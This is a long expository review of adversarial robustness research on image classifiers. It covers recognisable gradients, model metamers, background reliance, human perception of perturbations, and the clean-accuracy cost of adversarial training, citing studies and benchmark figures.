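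### Recognisable gradients and large perturbations

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used two kinds of picture to argue that adversarially trained networks match human vision. For one, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value of a photograph and displayed the result as an image, in which the pixels that most affect the loss stand out. The image looks like noise for ordinary networks but follows the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones, even though the researchers only rescaled it and clipped extreme values.

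The other kind of picture is an adversarial example with a very large budget. PGD generated these pictures as in any attack, but the allowed ℓ2 change was 4.7 on CIFAR-10, fifteen times the 0.314 used in training, and 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Attacks on ordinary networks still produced noisy versions of the original photograph, while attacks on robust networks often produced what looked like a member of another class. Blending such a picture with the original gave plausible images in between. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) also uses robust networks to edit features of an image smoothly, and argues that a training image can be approximately recovered from a robust network's representation of it.

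The earlier example with one broad and one narrow coordinate helps to explain the difference. In a linear classifier, the gradient is proportional to the weights. The ordinary classifier's weights of 2 and 30 point 78 degrees away from the line joining the two class averages, so an attacker who follows the gradient changes mainly the narrow coordinate. The robust classifier's weights of 1.37 and 0.98 point 27 degrees away from that line, so following its gradient moves an example roughly towards the other class's average.

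Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to be insensitive to them should be closer to human vision. This is a good reason to expect the network and people to share that insensitivity, but it doesn't imply that they are alike in any other way. The researchers also judged their evidence by eye, from pictures, and called the gradient experiments exploratory.

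### Smoothness and the position of the boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, looked for a condition that is enough to make perturbations recognisable. They began by approximating the loss near an image with a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

The most harmful change within the budget raises the last term to ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖. For an ℓ2 budget this norm is the ordinary length of the gradient, and for an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training therefore approximately minimises

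L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖

The term L(x) places the decision boundary between the classes, an effect Helland and VanHoudnos call orientation. The gradient penalty makes the loss change slowly around the training images, which they call smoothness. Smoothness makes an attack that follows the gradient less likely to get stuck before it reaches an image typical of the target class.

One experiment compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Each network was used to generate images from random noise by taking 2,048 gradient steps towards a target class, with no limit on how much the image could change. The ordinary network's images were mostly impossible to identify without knowing the target. A network trained with the gradient penalty, but without adversarial examples, produced recognisable parts, such as tyres, a ship's mast and something like antlers. Adversarial training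 gave the clearest images, including a striking deer and truck.

Robustness alone did not make a network's perturbations recognisable. When the researchers trained a network with TRADES and set the weight β to 10,000, the penalty outweighed everything else and the network labelled every image "ship". No attack can change that label, and the perturbations showed nothing. With β = 6, TRADES produced the most robust of the working networks, but its perturbations were less recognisable than those from two slightly less robust ones, though the researchers again judged this by eye. If their account is right, recognisable perturbations need only a smooth function that separates the classes well, which a network could learn without sharing much else with human vision.

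A classifier can also use a pattern that people recognise but that isn't part of the object being classified. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that perturbing images towards "horse" often added a rider. About 20% of the horse photographs in CIFAR-10 include a rider, so a rider predicts the label, but people don't need to see one to recognise a horse.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks and people sort the same images into the same classes. They used four ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and kept 42% to 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget.

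For each pair of networks, Reznik and colleagues searched for images that one network confidently assigned to class A and the other to class B. If f and g are the probabilities that the two networks give, the search minimises

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

which is close to zero only when both networks are almost certain. An earlier study that searched over pixels had often ended with images that nobody could recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead searched over the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling photographs. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 128 numbers that control the appearance of the picture and two that control the mixture of classes.

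The 1,008 images covered six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs drawn from eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship, with three images for each combination. Sixty people each judged 168 images online with no time limit, choosing between the two labels and saying how sure they were, so that every image received ten judgements.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with individual choices |
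|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to set it against another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with pairs of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

The figures near 50% are partly a result of the design. The two networks always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the four networks must average about 50%. A single network could still have scored well if the others had scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85.5%. In the actual experiment, none of the four stood out as closer to people.

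The results for the other networks are stronger evidence, because the experiment's design does not fix their average. On average, a network and a participant agreed on 67.3% of the images, while two participants agreed on 81.3%, so the networks differed from people more than people differed from each other. The 67.3% figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary photographs, because the images came from a search for ones that robust networks classify differently, and the 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time.

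Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, clean accuracy or robustness, measured as accuracy under PGD. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around photographs. These images lie farther away, where the training doesn't determine the boundaries between classes.

The study covers only one kind of robustness, ℓ∞ with a budget of 4/255, and a single trained copy of each network. The training recipes also varied, so differences between networks can't be attributed to their architecture. The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so the results don't show whether adversarial training makes a network's vision more or less like people's. Older work suggests it makes it more alike. In 2020, Golan and colleagues made images that robust and non-robust MNIST and CIFAR-10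 networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

### Model metamers

A network can also differ from people in what it ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied this with model metamers, which are images that produce almost the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer but may look quite different from it. The method resembles the one Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust training set, but it starts from white noise. Later layers depend on the image only through the matched layer, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

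If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. About twenty participants in each experiment chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. For ten ordinarily trained networks, recognition fell at later layers and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Late-layer metamers were also largely unrecognisable for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images whose textures were altered to make the networks rely more on shape.

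Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable in all five vision networks tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. A penalty that favours smooth pictures also made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, but by less, so adversarial training does more than reduce visible noise. People still recognised late-layer metamers from every network less well than natural images. The metamer and the photograph had nearly identical feature values in these layers, so the features of an adversarially trained network can't all be tied to the patterns people rely on.

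Feather and colleagues point out that this is possible because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore some changes that people ignore, but need not teach it to respond to changes that people notice.

The amount of robustness again mattered little to how recognisable a network's metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, were about equally robust. The version that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex.

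Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of the mismatch between a network and human vision is therefore specific to that trained network, which fits the lower agreement that Reznik and colleagues found when they targeted a network directly. Some apparently robust features may be peculiar to a single network, as some adversarial perturbations are.

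### Backgrounds as robust features

Background features can be robust without belonging to the object. The water around a ship looks much the same after any small change to the pixels, so a feature that responds to the water still predicts "ship" under adversarial attack.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. The paper studied linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. Ordinary training with enough data gives the spurious features no weight, because they add no information about the answer once the core features are known.

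Adversarial training can change this because it rewards spreading the weight. Suppose the hull of a ship and the water around it each give a signal of 1. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the hull, an ℓ2 attacker can reduce the total by ε. If it puts a weight of ½ on each, the total is still 1, but the attacker has to divide the budget and can reduce it by only

ε · √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71ε

An ℓ∞ attacker can change both signals by ε at once, so splitting the weight between them doesn't help. Using the water helps against this attacker only if its signal is larger. If the water's signal is 3, a weight of one third on it gives the same total, and the attacker can remove only ε/3. In Moayeri and colleagues' model, reliance on spurious features likewise grew with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks it grew only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

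They then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten using the ℓ2 distance and ten using ℓ∞. One test placed ImageNet-9 objects on new backgrounds and measured the background gap, which is the accuracy with a background from the same class minus the accuracy with a random one. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The largest effect they report was in a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

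The results were similar on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer and measured how much accuracy fell when the background didn't match the bird. Accuracy fell more in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than in ordinary networks. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, robust networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. They didn't show this extra loss on images with added noise or blur, which leave the usual backgrounds in place, so lower overall accuracy doesn't explain the effect.

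Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found the same tendency in 2022 by adding noise to only the object or only the background. If a_fg and a_bg are the accuracies with noise in the foreground and background, and ā is their average, relative foreground sensitivity is

(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A network that scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background has a value of 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group tested, well below ordinary ResNets, and the training budget made little difference. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when grey replaced the background. Networks relied especially heavily on the background to classify birds and ships, with twigs and water as cues.

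The evidence is consistent for ℓ2 training and weaker for ℓ∞ training, and all the adversarially trained networks in both studies were ResNets. It is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since the fragile patterns they describe are faint and these backgrounds are not. It also refutes the idea that spurious features always cause a network's vulnerability. In one experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. A procedure that removes fragile features would keep a cue like this but might delete a faint pattern on the pictured animal.

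### Human responses to small perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite assumption, that people don't respond to non-robust patterns at all. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a high-contrast mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were designed to fool ten networks at once. They changed each colour value by up to 32 of 255 steps, which was enough to be visible but not enough to change which class someone with time to look would choose.

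As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation had the same strength and texture but fooled the test networks less than 1.5% of the time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported these data again, with participants' error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher for upright perturbations (95% confidence interval). In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, the photograph might show an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and participants had to choose cat or dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

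Some of the extra errors may still have come from covering up useful detail. In a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a machine's labels for more conspicuous images, such as television static or collages of features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the design controlled for this.

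Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, so its visible content couldn't decide the answer, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants favoured the version that received higher scores from the networks. The average bias above chance was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals), and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

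The results of one of these experiments are especially hard to explain by image quality. People saw two versions of an image, one perturbed towards class A and the other towards class B, and were asked on some trials which looked more like A and on others which looked more like B. Someone choosing the sharper or less distorted version would give the same answer to both questions, but people's answers changed with the question. At a budget of 2 steps, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials, and a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Even at 16 steps, people made few mistakes when asked to name the object.

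The effect is real but small, and it doesn't prove that people use non-robust features. A perturbation also changes robust features slightly, as in the leakage from random labels, and someone comparing two versions of the same photograph could notice that change. The perturbations also had to work on six networks at once and survive rotation, scaling and shifting, which may favour patterns that are easier for people to see, much as sharing one perturbation among many images does. A stricter test would hold fixed the image features that a robust network uses, change only the remaining patterns, and check whether people's choices still changed.

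## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training is the most studied way to stop a network from using non-robust features, and it provides most of the evidence on how much those features contribute to clean accuracy. The evidence is indirect because part of the drop in clean accuracy may come from the harder training task rather than from missing features, as may be the case for the medical classifiers. The drop has also shrunk considerably since researchers first measured it, and the reasons help to separate its causes.

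### Larger budgets cost more

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. The ordinary network had 92.20% clean accuracy.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget | Ordinary network at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |
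| ℓ2, 0.08 | 91.77% | 84.70% | 45.60% |
| ℓ2, 0.31 | 88.38% | 68.69% | 8.80% |
| ℓ2, 1.25 | 75.75% | 39.76% | 3.30% |

Adversarial training with the smallest ℓ2 budget nearly doubled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, while training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points. Using clean images for half of each training batch recovered about five of those 13 points but lowered robust accuracy by four points.

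On MNIST, adversarial training with small perturbation budgets did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.31% with ordinary training, 99.36% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 99.41% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These gains equal five or ten test images, so they may be due to chance. The gains were clearer with small training sets. Tsipras and colleagues explain that the perturbed images act as extra training data there, if a good ordinary classifier would need to ignore such changes anyway. They suggest that this condition holds less well for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, where the benefit was weaker.

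Small budgets again had little effect on clean accuracy in recent results on larger photographs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports clean accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet for four architectures and several ℓ2 budgets. A ResNet-50 had 79.00% with ordinary training, 79.28% at a budget of 0.25, 74.30% at 1 and 69.88% at 3. At 0.25, its accuracy under attack was 73.60%, against 45.92% for the ordinary network. Two other architectures also lost almost no clean accuracy at this budget, but the fourth, VGG-16, lost 2.5 points. A network can therefore lose its most fragile features with little or no drop in clean accuracy, at least when the architecture suits the task.

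### Setting the trade-off with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES to let the experimenter choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They split a network's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attack can change the answer. For example, a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%.

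Training minimises a loss with one term for each part,

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and x′ is any image within the budget. The second term rewards giving x′ the same answer as x, whether or not that answer is right, and so pushes the boundary away from the images. A clean image already agrees with itself perfectly, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has to begin from a slightly randomised copy.

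Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). As β rose from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 44.68%, a gain of about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between β = 1 and β = 5, clean accuracy fell by another 5.3 points to 81.72%, but robust accuracy rose by only 6 points to 50.64%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

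They also gave an example in which gaining robustness lowers clean accuracy for any choice of β. Suppose the inputs are points on a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that gets every point right has a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The classes touch in this example, unlike those in the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured.

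Later networks have achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 did in 2019, so the trade-off measured there was not fixed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with several budgets. With a WideResNet-28-10 (a ResNet with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width), it reached 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 88.98% under attack at 1/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Drawing clean images more often raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. With a ResNet-18, the same change raised both accuracies. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports an objective that improves both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training.

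### The best current results

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had trained with 300 million generated images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The table compares the leading robust networks with the ordinary networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) uses as references.

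| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of ordinary reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 92.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 93.58% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes instead of ten, and its gap in clean accuracy is three times as large, at 17 points. With more classes, a network has to rely on finer distinctions, and a small change to the image can erase more of them.

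These gaps probably overstate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the reference networks may have a different architecture from the robust ones or more training data. The figures from *VanillaBench* also need some caution. For example, it puts the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 64%, ten points below the leaderboard's top figure.

The ℓ2 and ImageNet figures come from networks with MeanSparse, an operator added after training that suppresses small variations in each feature. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse seemed to raise the top network's robust accuracy to 75.28%, but attacks that took the operator into account reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. The 62.12% figure for ImageNet may also fall under such attacks.

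In 2026, Reznik and colleagues measured other ImageNet networks on a common sample of 1,000 images. Two were Swin-B transformers with the same number of parameters. The 2022 network had 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the 2024 network had 79.1% and 53.1%. The later training recipe gave better results on both measures, although the two networks may also have had different training data.

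### More images, real and generated

Comparing networks with the same architecture gives a better idea of how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra unlabeled photographs. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first labels the extra photographs, and a new network then trains adversarially on all the images. The last two rows of the table are from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which uses the same architecture and adds images from a diffusion model.

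| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Unlabelled | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Unlabelled | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Unlabelled | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial | Generated | 92.4% | 67.3% |
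| Adversarial, with diffusion features | Generated | 93.2% | 67.9% |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and an ordinary network trained without extra images fell from 7.9 points to 3.4 when the robust networks also trained on unlabelled photographs, and to 2.0 with the best method of 2026. Robust accuracy also rose. This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because extra images help ordinary networks too. When both kinds of network had the unlabelled photographs, the gap was 4.6 points.

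The method in the last row adds images and also trains the classifier's features to match those inside the diffusion model, which improved clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a lower clean accuracy of 89.85% with the same architecture and only 50,000 generated images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also explain how perturbed images with correct labels can make a classifier worse. Their example is linear regression with three inputs, where the true weights are, say, (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. Many weights fit it, and the method chooses the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0), also with its correct answer, 1. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to the truth, but the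 second has moved away from it. If test inputs vary ten times as much in the second direction as in the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to

1 · (½)² + 10 · (½)² = 2.75

A third example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error. In this account, clean accuracy falls because there are too few images to settle what the added perturbations leave open. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a larger clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is no larger than its clean error. The networks in the table still lost some clean accuracy, so the theorem doesn't fully carry over to them.

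The effect of more labelled images is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had found that it widened. Work by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile these results. In their model, the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label. Tsipras and colleagues may have observed the widening phase of the weak-attacker case and Raghunathan and colleagues the closing phase, though neither group tested this.

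The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of image change the classifier is trained to resist. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. A rotated cat is still a cat, so a classifier can learn to resist rotation without losing features it needs.

### How far scale can go

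Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images each, using generators of different quality. They then fitted the test loss under attack with

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. (This β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Both B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic.

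According to the fit, earlier networks were too large and their training datasets too small. A network with 79 million parameters reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy. It used the same training computation as the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. The largest run reached the 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy listed on the leaderboard. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 93.27% and 71.7%. Clean and robust accuracy therefore still rise together as training improves.

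But the fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The prediction is a long extrapolation from networks that reached at most 74%, and the fit covers only one architecture and one small dataset. Because it predicts only robust accuracy, it is little evidence of how much clean accuracy would eventually be lost.

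To see why a limit might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked ones. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images. An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest showed nothing clear.

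Assuming people would have recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the fit. With the 727 images excluded, human accuracy was 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. These numbers are rough because there were three raters, all from the research team. The match with the predicted limit may also be partly luck.

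The study still weakens a common argument that the loss in clean accuracy can't be inherent. Raghunathan and colleagues reason that perturbations are imperceptible by definition, so people are both accurate and robust, and a perfect classifier must exist. At 8/255, that premise fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, because an attacker using a strongly robust network can change what they show. No classifier can give such an image its original label and also correctly label what it now shows.

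The loss in clean accuracy has at least two parts. One comes from limited data and imperfect training, and better methods have already removed much of it. The other arises when the allowed perturbation is large enough to turn an image into one of another class, and more data can't remove it. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from each part, or from patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues allows a permanent loss from such patterns, but the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that any such loss there is now at most a few points at 8/255, if the ordinary WideResNet is a fair comparison.

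### Too much invariance

A network can also fail by giving the same answer after a small change to an image leads people to assign it a new class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such an image an invariance adversarial example. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change alters the network's answer but not the class people see.

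Under any simple measure of distance, it is hard to prevent a classifier from reacting to meaningless changes without making it miss meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A classifier that keeps the same label under every change of this size will mislabel the pineapple.

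The experiments used an automatic attack on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks of the time could resist large perturbations.

1. Take a test digit, such as a 3.
2. Slightly rotate and shift the training images of all other digits, and find the one closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allows.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of the digits and the hand-made changes on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

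Tramèr and colleagues compared the networks' labels with people's on the digits whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network trained adversarially at that budget never did. This result rests on only a few dozen images, but robust networks also agreed with people less than the ordinary one did at a budget of 0.4 and under an attack that could change a few pixels by any amount. Agreement fell as the training budget grew, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

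A valid mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. Its certified robustness included keeping the label 3 on a digit that had been changed into a 5.

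All these networks classified 99% of unmodified digits correctly. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the damage here, because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits and nothing like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the dataset contains overly robust features, which predict the label in the data and survive changes that alter the meaning. They suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. It should be a poor predictor of whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains predictive after an ℓ∞ change of 0.4. Such a feature is useful and robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but it isn't human-aligned.

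Training networks with small rotations and shifts as well as perturbations made it harder for them to rely on these features, and their agreement with people improved. At large perturbation budgets, they still agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

The MNIST budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the 8/255 used for photographs, so the MNIST results don't transfer directly. But smaller changes can alter what people see in colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and noise of size 25/255 that reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Some researchers had tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to resist even larger changes, of 32/255.

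### Small changes of meaning in photographs

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They wanted images that differ as little as possible from a given photograph but belong to another class, which they call counterfactual examples. A diffusion model made them. Such a model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, Yeats and colleagues pushed the picture towards the target class and pulled it back towards the original photograph x₀. The aim was to draw images x with probability proportional to

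p(x | target class) · exp( −√2 · Σ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| / σ )

where the sum runs over all colour values and σ = 0.2. The first factor favours convincing members of the target class, and the second favours images that leave most values of the photograph alone. No classifier takes part, so the changes can't be aimed at the weaknesses of a particular one.

For each dataset, they made 200,000 such images from 10,000 training photographs, with two images per photograph for each target class. Ordinary networks usually gave these images the target label. Adversarially trained networks did so much less often, and the larger their perturbation budget, the more often they gave the label of the original photograph. When the target was the original class, the robust networks did about as well as on the photographs themselves, so the diffusion model's style doesn't explain their failures on the other images.

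Clean accuracy fell steeply over the same range of ℓ2 budgets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.9% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 54.5% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 47.5% |

Raising the adversarial training budget beyond 0.5 made the network less accurate even against the attack in the last column. The losses in accuracy were already present on the training images. Robust networks were less confident about photographs that were close to their counterfactuals, and the distance to the counterfactual accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN.

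On SVHN, training collapsed at attack budgets of 0.5 or more. Yeats and colleagues point out that many SVHN counterfactuals are about 1 away from the original image. If a photographed 3 and a similar 8 are 1 apart, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can change both into the same midpoint image, which the network is then trained to label as both 3 and 8. This is consistent with the collapse, but they didn't test it directly.

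Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust and semantic features overlap significantly, contrary to the common assumption that people can't interpret non-robust features. Their evidence supports this only in part, because no people judged the images. They took the high accuracy of ordinary networks as a sign that the class had really changed, but ordinary networks also respond to faint patterns that people don't see, and a diffusion model could add such patterns while making a picture typical of the target class. They also saw failures when they inspected the SVHN images. Closeness to a counterfactual may partly measure how ambiguous a photograph originally was, and an ambiguous photograph would be hard for any network that can't memorise it.

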